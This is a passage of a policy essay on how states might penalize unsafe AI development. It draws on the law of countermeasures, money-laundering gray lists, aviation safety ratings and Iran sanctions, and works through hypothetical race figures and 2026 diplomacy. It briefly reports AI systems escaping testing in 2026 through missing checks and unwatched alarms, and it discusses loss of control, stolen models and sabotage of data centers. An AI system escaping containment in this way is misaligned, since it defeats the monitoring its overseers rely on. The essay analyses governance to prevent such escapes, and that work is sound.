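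- The state taking them must be an injured one. Whether others may act on behalf of a wider group is controversial, and the Commission deliberately left the question open.
- They must be commensurate with the injury suffered, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved.
- They must aim to make the other state comply, and must not be a punishment. They should be reversible where possible and end once that state has both stopped its breach and made reparation for the harm.

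Each of the first three conditions is hard to meet when a state has only created a risk. Under a duty of best efforts, a careless state has broken no law until a crossing happens. If a treaty instead required certain precautions, a state that skipped them would be in breach, but its neighbors would not have been injured in the ordinary sense. They could certainly demand that it end the breach, but beyond that they would have only the disputed right to act for the group.

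Proportionality is harder still, because a response must be commensurate with the injury, and an unsafe practice may not have caused any. The law does consider more than financial loss. In a 1978 dispute, France stopped an American airline from switching to a smaller plane in London on flights from the US West Coast, and the United States suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted the heavier response because they weighed the principle at stake as well as the companies' losses. But in the Danube case, the Court found that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river was a disproportionate response to Hungary's breach.

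If a tribunal treated expected harm as an injury, the law of countermeasures would permit roughly the harm-based penalty. In the invented example, a careless state imposes $100 billion of expected harm on others each year, so the countermeasure would be about a fifth of the $482 billion needed to offset race pressure. A harm-based penalty is too small when the prize for winning is large.

A practice penalty fits the last condition well. An annual sanction that ends when a state starts monitoring its tests gives the state a reason to comply. A crossing penalty imposed after the escaped system has been shut down is harder to justify as a way to induce compliance, except to make the state pay for the damage.

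Retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act that needs no prior breach of law by the other state, avoids all of these conditions. The Commission's examples include limiting diplomatic contacts, imposing embargoes and withdrawing voluntary aid. A state that has no duty to sell advanced chips to a careless rival may stop selling them without showing an injury or keeping the response in proportion. The same applies to shared research, access to computing power and technical help. These measures could also take away a careless state's lead, which has more effect than a fine in the models of AI races.

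Whether a measure counts as retorsion depends on what the state has promised. A higher tariff on a fellow member of the World Trade Organization often breaks WTO rules, and members normally need the organization's permission before suspending trade benefits in response to a violation. Export restrictions may also conflict with those rules unless a national security exception covers them. A coalition that planned to use such penalties could authorize them in its own treaty.

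The freedom that makes retorsion useful also makes it easy to abuse. A government can withhold chips, without giving a reason, because a rival's laboratories are dangerous or because they are successful. If the target cannot tell which, it has no incentive to improve its practices. Published standards and an assessment by someone other than the state withholding the chips would make the reason clearer. Retorsion also depends on having something to withhold, so in AI the few states in the chip supply chain could impose far heavier penalties than everyone else.

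### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) penalizes states for poor practice without a treaty or a court. The G7 governments founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now has 40 members, including the United States, China and the European Commission. It publishes 40 recommendations on matters such as how banks should check their customers. Assessors from other governments visit each country and give it one of four grades on each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. Since 2013 they have also graded how well each country's system works in practice, rating it from high to low on 11 outcomes.

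In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, a country came under special review if it met any of several numerical tests, such as being rated partially compliant or worse on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations, or low on at least six of the 11 outcomes. It then normally had a year to improve. If it did not improve enough, the FATF could put it on a public list of countries under increased monitoring, known as the gray list, with an agreed plan of reforms. The FATF also has a shorter black list, which in 2025 contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and calls on other countries to take stronger precautions when dealing with those on it.

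A state can be listed without proof that its weak rules led to a particular crime, so the listing is a pure practice penalty. Most of the cost comes from banks and investors, who respond by checking transactions more slowly, charging more or leaving. The threat is believable because they act mostly to protect themselves, and no coalition has to agree on sanctions each year.

The cost of gray-listing appears to be large, though estimates vary. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that gray-listing reduced capital inflows to 89 emerging and developing countries by an average of 7.6 percent of national output. A drop in capital inflows is not an equal loss of income. Listed countries also often have other problems that put off investors, and a statistical model may not fully separate the effects of those problems from the effect of listing. Collin,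 Cook and Soramäki (2016) found a smaller effect, with listed countries receiving up to 10 percent fewer international payments. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found no general effect on bank flows.

The evidence that countries change their rules is stronger. The first lists, published in 2000 and 2001, named 23 countries and territories, including Russia, Israel and the Philippines. All of them had reformed enough to be removed by 2006. Morse (2019) found that countries on the later lists were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing, and attributed this to pressure from financial markets.

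It is less clear that the reforms reduce crime. Critics often say that governments pass the required laws without enforcing them, and the grades for outcomes were partly a response to this criticism. Pol (2020) estimated that the worldwide system reduces criminal finances by less than 0.1 percent. Estimates of criminal money are rough, but even if the true figure were much higher, complying with the recommendations would still leave most of the harm in place. An AI regime would face the same danger because it would also grade what governments do instead of counting crossings.

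Another criticism is that the lists favor the powerful. Of the 25 countries on the gray list in February 2025, 14 were in Africa. Poorer countries often have weaker regulators, so this alone doesn't prove bias. But in 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for failing to ensure that officials could find out who owned American companies. Its other grades kept it out of special review, although a weakness of this kind in the world's largest financial center probably helps criminals more than many weaknesses in a small country. The FATF has listed some of its own members, including Turkey, South Africa and Iceland, but listing a great power would be much harder because members decide by consensus. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on either list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

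The FATF's procedure would be easier to copy for AI than its leverage. A peer-run body could grade states' oversight of AI, give a state with weak oversight a year to improve, and list it publicly if it didn't. Cloud companies, insurers and investors might treat the listing as a warning. The FATF has leverage because countries on its gray list need foreign banks more than those banks need them. An AI list would put less pressure on the United States and China, because other countries want their AI systems.

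### Grading the regulator in aviation

Aviation authorities have graded foreign governments' safety oversight for more than 30 years. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island. Its inspectors check whether a country's aviation authority has the laws, trained staff, licensing, surveillance and enforcement that international standards require, rather than assessing each airline. The FAA rates countries that meet the standards Category 1 and the rest Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but can't add new ones, and US airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight codes.

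The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021, after finding that its aviation authority fell short of minimum standards in several areas. No crash prompted the decision. Mexican airlines had to postpone new routes just as travel was recovering from the pandemic, while U.S. airlines could still add flights to Mexico. Over the next two years, FAA experts made repeated trips to help the Mexican authority, and Mexico changed its aviation law. The FAA restored the higher rating in September 2023.

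Mexico had already spent about four months in Category 2 in 2010, so its first round of reforms did not last. The penalty was moderate and reversible, it targeted what a government controls, and the body that imposed it also helped fix the problem. Mexico reformed, but it had to do so twice, which suggests that an AI regime would have to keep inspecting states after they improved.

The European Union relies more on bans. Its Air Safety List, first published in 2006 after several crashes that killed many Europeans, names airlines that may not fly to the EU. The European Commission decides which airlines to list, with advice from member states' experts. When the Commission doubts a country's regulator, it can ban every airline that the regulator certifies. In June 2025 the list contained 169 airlines, 142 of them listed because authorities in 17 states did not supervise them adequately. Indonesia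 received a much heavier penalty than Mexico. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, let some return from 2009, and lifted the last bans in 2018.

A collective ban can unfairly punish a careful airline for its regulator's failings, and a penalty on a state would do the same to a careful AI laboratory. The EU allows an airline to show that it is safe despite weak supervision, and it lifted its ban on several Indonesian airlines years before the rest. A coalition restricting chips could make a similar exception for laboratories that admitted outside inspectors. That would protect careful companies but relieve some of the pressure on their government.

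The law made these penalties easier to impose. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of modern aviation, requires states to accept one another's certificates for aircraft and crews, but only if the standards behind them meet the international minimum. An airline also needs a country's permission to run regular flights there. Refusing that permission to a badly supervised airline is therefore close to retorsion, and the refusing government doesn't have to prove that anyone has been injured.

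Only one case in this field involves a great power. In April 2022 the EU banned 21 Russian airlines because Russia had let them fly foreign-owned planes without valid safety certificates. The Commission insisted that this was a technical decision and not another sanction over Ukraine. That may be true, but Russia had little reason to believe it. The ban also had almost no effect on Russia, because the two sides had already closed their airspace to each other.

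Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The crashes raised doubts about the FAA itself, which had left much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing's own employees. No major aviation authority gave the United States a lower rating, but China, the EU and others grounded the plane before the FAA did, and later insisted on making their own checks before it could fly again. Penalizing the product is probably the more realistic model for a country that other states are reluctant to grade, and governments could similarly keep a powerful state's AI models out of their markets. Grounding a plane removes the danger from a country's own skies, but a market ban would not stop a laboratory from running a dangerous system at home.

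Aviation regulators also know far more about the dangers in their field than AI assessors do about theirs. Aviation standards reflect decades of crashes, and a shortage of inspectors is a known cause of safety problems. Nobody has shown which features of AI oversight prevent crossings.

### Sanctions on Iran for undeclared nuclear work

Governments care less about banking and aviation than about national security. Iran is the best-known case in which other states imposed heavy penalties for conduct closely tied to a state's security, well before the event they feared.

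Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran may use nuclear energy peacefully but must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to check. In 2002 an opposition group revealed two secret sites. The agency concluded in 2003 that Iran had hidden enrichment and other work for 18 years, but said it had so far found no evidence connecting that work to a weapons program. Much later, it reported that Iran had done coordinated work relevant to a bomb before the end of 2003. The first finding against Iran was therefore that it had broken its duties to report, which didn't require proof that it intended to build a weapon.

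The agency's board of 35 governments judged that Iran was not complying, and in 2006 it reported the case to the UN Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, which the treaty does not forbid, and imposed sanctions later that year when Iran refused. The United States and the European Union added much heavier restrictions on oil and banking in 2012. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half within about two years, and its economy shrank by more than 5 percent in one year.

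Iran still expanded its enrichment program, from a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in 2006 to about 19,000 by late 2013. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, it accepted close inspection, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped almost all its enriched uranium abroad in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran gradually expanded its program again. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September.

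The penalties on Iran probably helped to bring about the 2015 agreement, but they took nine years and cost Iran a far larger share of its annual output than the 1.6 percent that would deter carelessness in the invented AI race. Iran bore the cost because it valued the program for its security and prestige, and a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power might do the same. The collapse of the agreement also suggests that a penalty on unsafe practices loses its effect when a state can't count on the penalty staying lifted after it improves.

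The American response to nuclear tests by India and Pakistan in May 1998 was closer to a crossing penalty. A US law passed in advance required heavy sanctions on states like these that tested a bomb, and President Clinton imposed them. Within months, Congress let him waive many of them, partly to help American farmers who exported wheat to Pakistan. President Bush lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Neither country gave up its weapons. After the tests, the sanctions could prevent little, but they continued to hurt the United States. India and Pakistan had tested on purpose, however, so the episode is weak evidence about accidental crossings.

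Iran's motives resemble those of an AI power, but its nuclear work is easier to inspect. Inspectors can weigh uranium and test a building's dust for traces of it. A trained AI model is a file that engineers can copy, and a careless test may leave no trace outside the laboratory's own records. The Security Council is also a poor model for enforcement against the leading AI developers, since the United States and China can both veto its decisions.

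### A negligence doctrine for stolen nuclear material

The closest proposal to penalizing a state for an accident it failed to prevent comes from writing on nuclear terrorism. Terrorists could get bomb material from a government that guarded its stocks badly, even if it did not intend to help them. In *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2005), Anders Corr proposed a "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would hold a state responsible if its negligence had let terrorists obtain the material. The threat would give such governments a reason to pay for better guards. Robert Gallucci (2006), a former American diplomat, suggested a similar threat of retaliation against states that let material leak, whether or not they intended to.

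Corr's doctrine applies to a careless state after an attack, so it would punish neither A nor B in the earlier table. It spares a careful state that was unlucky, but it relies on a threat to act after the catastrophe. It also requires somebody to trace the material to its source and show that the state had guarded it badly. Laboratories can sometimes identify the source of nuclear material from its composition, but a stolen AI model may carry no identifying mark.

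Michael Levi, in a 2008 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that threatening negligent states could make nuclear terrorism more likely. If a Russian or Pakistani official discovered that nuclear material was missing, his government would need American help to find it before terrorists used it. A government that expected retaliation would have a strong reason to stay silent. The same objection applies to AI systems that escape or are stolen, because other states could protect their networks if they were warned in the first hours.

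The threat is also hard to believe when the negligent state is powerful. If a bomb made from stolen Russian material destroyed an American city, the United States would still have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power that had not wanted the bombing. Corr's proposal might work better with milder penalties, but these would seem trivial after such a disaster, and his doctrine includes none that apply before one. Governments that wanted to encourage better security without threatening war would have to penalize poor protection of nuclear material before any is stolen.

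American policy never went as far as Corr wanted. Successive administrations promised to hold "fully accountable" any state that supported or enabled terrorists seeking such weapons, but their examples, such as financing and safe haven, were of deliberate help. In 2004 the Security Council required every state to secure and account for nuclear material with "appropriate effective" measures. This is an obligation of conduct, with no inspectors or fixed penalty.

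The most practical work on careless protection of nuclear sites relied on helping the state responsible. Starting in 1991, the United States paid for fences, alarms and accounting systems at sites in Russia and other former Soviet states, until Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014. Nobody had to agree on how negligent Russia was, and Russian officials could admit weaknesses without being punished. A leading AI power would need the money less and worry more about what foreign engineers might learn. It might still accept shared methods for containing and monitoring dangerous systems, since one that escaped from its own laboratories would threaten it first.

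## Who would penalize an AI power, and for what

Foreign inspectors have had most influence over states that needed something from them, such as flights, bank transfers or money for better locks. The United States and China need less. Their companies do most of the work on the most advanced AI systems, and their governments are also the ones best able to penalize another state. Several writers have proposed penalties for AI that would apply before any harm. Most of these would penalize a state for how advanced its AI is, whatever precautions it takes. The proposals that do judge precautions need enforcers, and by late November 2026 no government had volunteered to penalize either power over safety.

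### What would trigger each penalty

*Refining MAIM* criticizes the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. MAIM stands for mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and going as far as strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and his coauthors think this threat of sabotage already exists. They want governments to make it more stable, for example by agreeing on the order of escalation and building data centers away from cities.

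Their reasoning covers both ways such a project could end. If the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. The rivals have reason to attack in either case, so better containment would not protect a project from sabotage. It could even invite an attack from a government that fears domination, because it makes the project more likely to succeed. A cyberattack on a laboratory might also disable the monitoring that keeps its systems contained.

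Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until it could be developed safely, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a state could break the rule by repeating a training run that a company had already done. The treaty would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence and forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end chips, worth about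 $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

The coalition would enforce these rules with controls on chip exports, sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt a forbidden project if those failed. Article XII of the draft allows "protective actions" as a last resort. A party with credible evidence that a state is building superintelligence, or is about to, could use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy equipment by force, even if that state never signed. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, economic measures or an appeal to the UN Security Council would come first. The acting state would have to announce what would end the action and stop once the forbidden work had stopped, and it could not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

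Those limits make Article XII more predictable than MAIM, because the target knows it can end the punishment by stopping the work, though no amount of testing or containment would be enough to end it.

The United States and China would also be the first members of the council that governs the treaty. Scher and colleagues think a determined coalition led by the two could bring in other developers or suppress their work. This seems plausible, since they estimate that the next closest state is a couple of years behind. But if one of the two cheated, the other would have to punish it, and the threat would be much the same as in MAIM.

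*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty that would use the size of a training run only to decide which developers to audit. The audits would cover the developers' models, their security and how they are run. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The proposals reviewed in the paper put the audit threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

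These audits would cover many of the safety practices that matter to a crossing. Their weak part is testing the models themselves. Scholefield and colleagues cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. If the institutes relied mainly on such tests, they would pause capable systems, including some that their developers had contained well. If a government told its developers to ignore the pause, other states would still have to decide how to respond.

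In 2026 the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, proposed trading access to chips for a mutual slowdown in AI development. If the buyer sped up again, the supplier could penalize it by stopping shipments. This would work better against China than against the United States, because the United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips. China would have to punish an American breach some other way, such as by withholding critical minerals.

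China's demand for the chips may also be shrinking. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the H200, made by the American company Nvidia, is the most advanced chip China can buy under license. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s while it built its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind. If China wants fewer American chips, it would lose less by breaking the deal.

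Another October 2026 proposal would replace most punishment with limits on chip production. More than two dozen researchers want manufacturers to stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, this would halt frontier training for perhaps ten years. The plan depends on the near-monopolies in the chip supply chain, and it would hold back careful and careless developers alike.

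The proposal closest to penalizing unsafe practices comes from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues. The paper suggests an international organization that would certify governments for how well they oversee AI developers. Member states would refuse to import goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. The organization is modeled partly on the international bodies that set standards for aviation and for preventing money laundering.

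| Proposal | What triggers the penalty | The penalty | Who imposes it | What it targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A bid for dominance through AI | Sabotage, up to strikes on data centers | Any rival able to do it | Capability |
| Scher and colleagues | Training or research beyond the limits, or unmonitored chips | Chip controls and sanctions, then force | A coalition led by the United States and China | Capability |
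| Scholefield and colleagues | Auditors find the risk of a large model unacceptable | A pause in development | A network of safety institutes | Risk, above a size threshold |
| LawAI's trade | A party speeds up again | Loss of chips | The states that supply chips | Speed |
| Trager and colleagues | A government's oversight falls below the standard | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Member states | Risk |

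A practice penalty in the strict sense would spare a state that leads the world in AI and takes thorough precautions, and would punish a state that lags behind and takes none. Only certification would do both. The conditional treaty would spare the careful leader if its auditors judged well, but a careless lagging state could avoid the penalty by staying below the threshold. Sabotage and the ban on large training runs would hit the careful leader and leave the lagging state mostly unaffected.

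Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain how frontier AI is developed and deployed in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. A state could follow these constraints and still lead in AI, so breaching them would be a suitable trigger for a penalty on unsafe practices. However, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared limits on the spread of dangerous AI, a regime based on verification, and an international monopoly on development, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible.

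### Why a leader that expects punishment anyway won't become safer

A penalty gives a state a reason to be careful only if care makes the penalty less likely. Suppose a state is ahead in AI and hears that others may sanction it. It thinks there is a probability *m* that they object to its carelessness. In that case they would sanction it nine times in ten if it were careless and never if it were careful. Otherwise they object to its lead, and would sanction it equally often whatever precautions it took. With a penalty of size *F*, taking care lowers the state's expected penalty by

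*m* × 0.9 × *F*.

In the hypothetical race, a year of carelessness was worth $482 billion to a state after accounting for the risk to itself, so the penalty must be at least $482 billion ÷ (0.9 × *m*).

| How likely the state thinks it is that others object to carelessness | Smallest penalty that makes care worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Certain | $540 billion |
| 50 percent | $1.1 trillion |
| 20 percent | $2.7 trillion |
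| Zero | No penalty is large enough |

If other states can impose at most $1 trillion, as the earlier example assumed, the penalty works only when the target puts the probability above about 54 percent. Even a coalition that sincerely cares only about safety will fail if the target doesn't believe it.

A government that thinks it is being punished for its lead will respond to that rather than to complaints about its safety practices. It might move its data centers underground, keep its progress secret, or hurry to finish before its rivals can act. All three make outside inspection harder, and hurrying also adds to the danger directly.

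American chip controls show how hard the two motives can be to separate. They are probably the largest penalty now in force between the two AI powers, and they would keep Chinese developers from buying the best chips however carefully those developers tested or contained their systems. Bessent gave a safety reason for a competitive goal when he said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks.

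Other states could make their motive clearer by publishing their standards and applying them to states that are behind in AI, including their own allies. A coalition interested only in the race would have no reason to hold those states to the standards.

Scher and colleagues would reject much of this reasoning because they doubt that precautions can make superintelligence safe. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align such a system with human values. If the best available care cut the chance of losing control of a superintelligence from 60 percent to 50 percent, it would be reckless to exempt a careful leader from punishment. Building the system at all would be the unsafe practice, so a penalty on capability would also be a penalty on unsafe practice.

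Their argument is strong for systems that people do not understand and could not shut down. It is weaker for the systems of 2026, whose escapes from testing involved missing checks and neglected alarms that an ordinary inspector could have asked about. A limit on training would also have to bind the states that enforce it, and a leading state could not then easily dismiss the limit as an attempt to hold it back. A limit on capability reduces race pressure because it removes the lead a state might gain by being careless, but it gives states no reason to be careful with the systems they may still build.

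### Sanctions between equals

The rival has the strongest reason to punish a careless AI power. In the invented race, one state's carelessness costs the other $500 billion a year in lost chances of winning and does $90 billion a year of expected harm outside the careless state. If the rival would bear a fifth of that harm, or $18 billion, about 96 percent of what it gains by stopping the carelessness comes from its better chance of winning. The careless state can make the same calculation, so it has good grounds to think that *m* is low. A country outside the race that would bear 2 percent of the harm has only $1.8 billion a year at stake. Its concern for safety is easier to believe, but it would not start a trade war for that sum.

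Sanctions have a mixed record. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, counted 204 cases over about a century and judged that about a third at least partly achieved their aim. About half of those seeking a modest policy change succeeded. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. The higher success rate for modest aims is encouraging for penalties that demand better monitoring, although a government in an AI race may not consider any slowdown modest.

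Daniel Drezner argues in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that states are quick to sanction adversaries, but that adversaries concede less than allies do because each concession may leave them weaker in the next dispute. By this reasoning, the United States could get more from Britain than from China with the same threat, and China would resist even a demand it could easily meet.

Russia is the most heavily sanctioned great power of recent times. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut most of its large banks off from international payments. Russia's economy shrank by a little over 1 percent that year and grew by more than 3 percent the next, and the war continued. China's economy is about nine times as large as Russia's. The United States has the largest economy and issues the currency that most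 financial sanctions depend on.

The two AI powers can also retaliate in kind. In autumn 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms it already restricted, and China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, both governments suspended these measures for a year.

The same exchange was starting again in November 2026. On November 16 the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China's suspension of its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics, was due to end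 later that month.

The United States and China can each penalize the other, but it is less clear how long either would accept the resulting harm to itself. They sanction each other for commercial and military advantage, then lift the sanctions in exchange for concessions on other matters. A penalty for unsafe AI practices would become part of the same bargaining. An American president might drop it in return for soybean purchases, and Chinese officials would then learn that they could get such penalties lifted without making AI development safer.

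The two governments might need much smaller penalties if they came to see restraint as in their own interest. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each of them. With the invented numbers, which set the cost of a crossing to the responsible state at $2 trillion, each government still does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. But carelessness adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk of a crossing, so leaders who believed that a crossing would cost their own country more than about $56 trillion, almost two years of American output, would be careful without any penalty.

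Leaders who think losing control of AI could end their state would certainly judge the harm to be greater than that. Some might still hesitate if they thought a reckless rival would cause the disaster anyway. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require the two countries to trust each other. Wagman formerly headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, and the idea resembles that field's system of mutual inspection.

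### Coalitions that control markets or chips

Smaller states could act together. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarizes a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. This would penalize companies for unsafe practices, but it would affect their government only if the companies complained loudly enough at home.

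The revenue lost through exclusion might be too small to change a race. Suppose American developers earned $200 billion a year abroad and the coalition controlled half of that market. Exclusion would cost them $100 billion a year, about a fifth of what it would take to offset race pressure. Coalition members would also lose access to the excluded systems, and any member could regain it by leaving.

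Some of these countries have more control over the chip supply. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korean companies make most of the specialized memory that goes with them, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals. If all of these suppliers stopped, American AI companies would run short of new hardware within months. However, much of this equipment contains American technology, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defense, so they are unlikely to cut off its supply over a California laboratory's poor monitoring of its tests.

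So far the chip-producing states have moved closer to the United States. On November 15, 2026, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and six other countries joined it in a declaration on securing AI supply chains (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to follow. A group like this could deny chips to China, or to a smaller country that allowed unsafe AI development, but it would be hard to use against the United States, which leads it.

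American threats also discourage smaller states from using access to their markets as leverage. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies, and to restrict exports of American chips to them. A coalition that excluded American AI systems on safety grounds could expect the same threat, and its members would have to decide whether they feared a crossing more than losing the chips.

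### When the punisher is racing too

A government that penalizes others for carelessness while its own laboratories cut the same corners will be accused of hypocrisy. The hypocrisy matters because it is evidence about motive. A state that accepts the standard itself probably does so because it cares about safety, while a state that exempts itself is more likely to be using safety as an excuse. The target's practices are equally unsafe in either case, so a coalition could reasonably ignore the hypocrisy if it only had to decide whether the penalty is deserved.

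Suppose the target initially thinks the punisher is equally likely to be sincere or pretending. It expects a sincere punisher to follow its own standard nine times in ten, and a pretender two times in ten. If the punisher follows the standard, the target's belief that it is sincere rises to 82 percent, and the smallest penalty that would deter the target is about $650 billion. If the punisher exempts itself, that belief falls to 11 percent, and the penalty would have to be about $4.8 trillion. So a state would gain most of the deterrence it could hope for by first opening its own laboratories to inspectors.

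The United States would have particular trouble accusing others of unsafe development, because the 2026 break-ins that led to public inquiries all involved American developers. China could point to them if Washington complained about Chinese laboratories. Chinese developers publish less about their own failures, so an American official could fairly answer that nobody knows how many they have had, but that would persuade few people in Beijing.

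Nuclear diplomacy suggests that an agreement can survive hypocrisy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their weapons while the other members renounce them, and in return the five promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The other members have complained for decades that the five have not done so, but nearly every country has remained in the treaty. However, the states imposing penalties were much stronger than most of their targets, and many of the states that renounced weapons did not badly want them, whereas China and the United States both want advanced AI.

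### What governments had done by late November 2026

In September, Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN General Assembly. Its first 22 signatories, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, asked companies for pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Those meetings would be triggered by AI capabilities, and the call includes no penalties.

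Neither the United States nor China signed the call at its launch. enikos.gr's *AI*, citing Politico, adds that the text does not ask for a slowdown, and that President Alexander Stubb of Finland hoped more countries would join and thought some kind of guardrails would be in both powers' interest. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* later reported that more than 30 countries were behind the call. The leaders' proposals it lists from the Assembly include a UN convention from Türkiye and mandatory testing and incident reporting from Germany and Singapore, but no sanctions against a state.

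The next initiative came from Paris on November 9, when governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that seven companies took part, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that developers agreed to disclose known risks and plan ways of interrupting their models. The announcement included no timetable or system of sanctions. Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which would make it harder to say that any state had fallen short.

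The United States and China have talked mainly to each other. In September they agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and on a channel for AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). An incident channel could help governments penalize unsafe practices, since they can judge how another government handles failures only if they hear about them. It could equally turn out that neither side admits any failures through the channel.

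Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement resembles the existing understanding on nuclear launches and concerns a decision that leaders make themselves, so it does not cover accidental crossings. China's state news agency quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent AI security risks together and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

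Trump said that he and Xi both favored safeguards "at least on a minimal basis", as iDNES.cz reported in Czech in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". A government with that policy is unlikely to accept foreign grading of its AI practices or to help create the body that does the grading.

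No state appears to have penalized the United States over the 2026 incidents, though investigators in several places pursued the companies. Australia had the clearest grievance, the Medicare breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, and in November Australia also signed the American declaration on supply chains. His government evidently treated the breach as a company's failing and saw no reason to penalize Washington for allowing it.

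The American government took the fastest action of the year, against an American developer. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it could not provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person without a license. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut them down for everyone, and Fable 5 returned to the public on June 30. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticizes the order as a blunt tool and says that the United States has no standard process for assessing the security risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies. Washington could clearly stop a dangerous system within days. Foreign governments might do better to ask why Washington had not required better monitoring, rather than try to punish the laboratories themselves.

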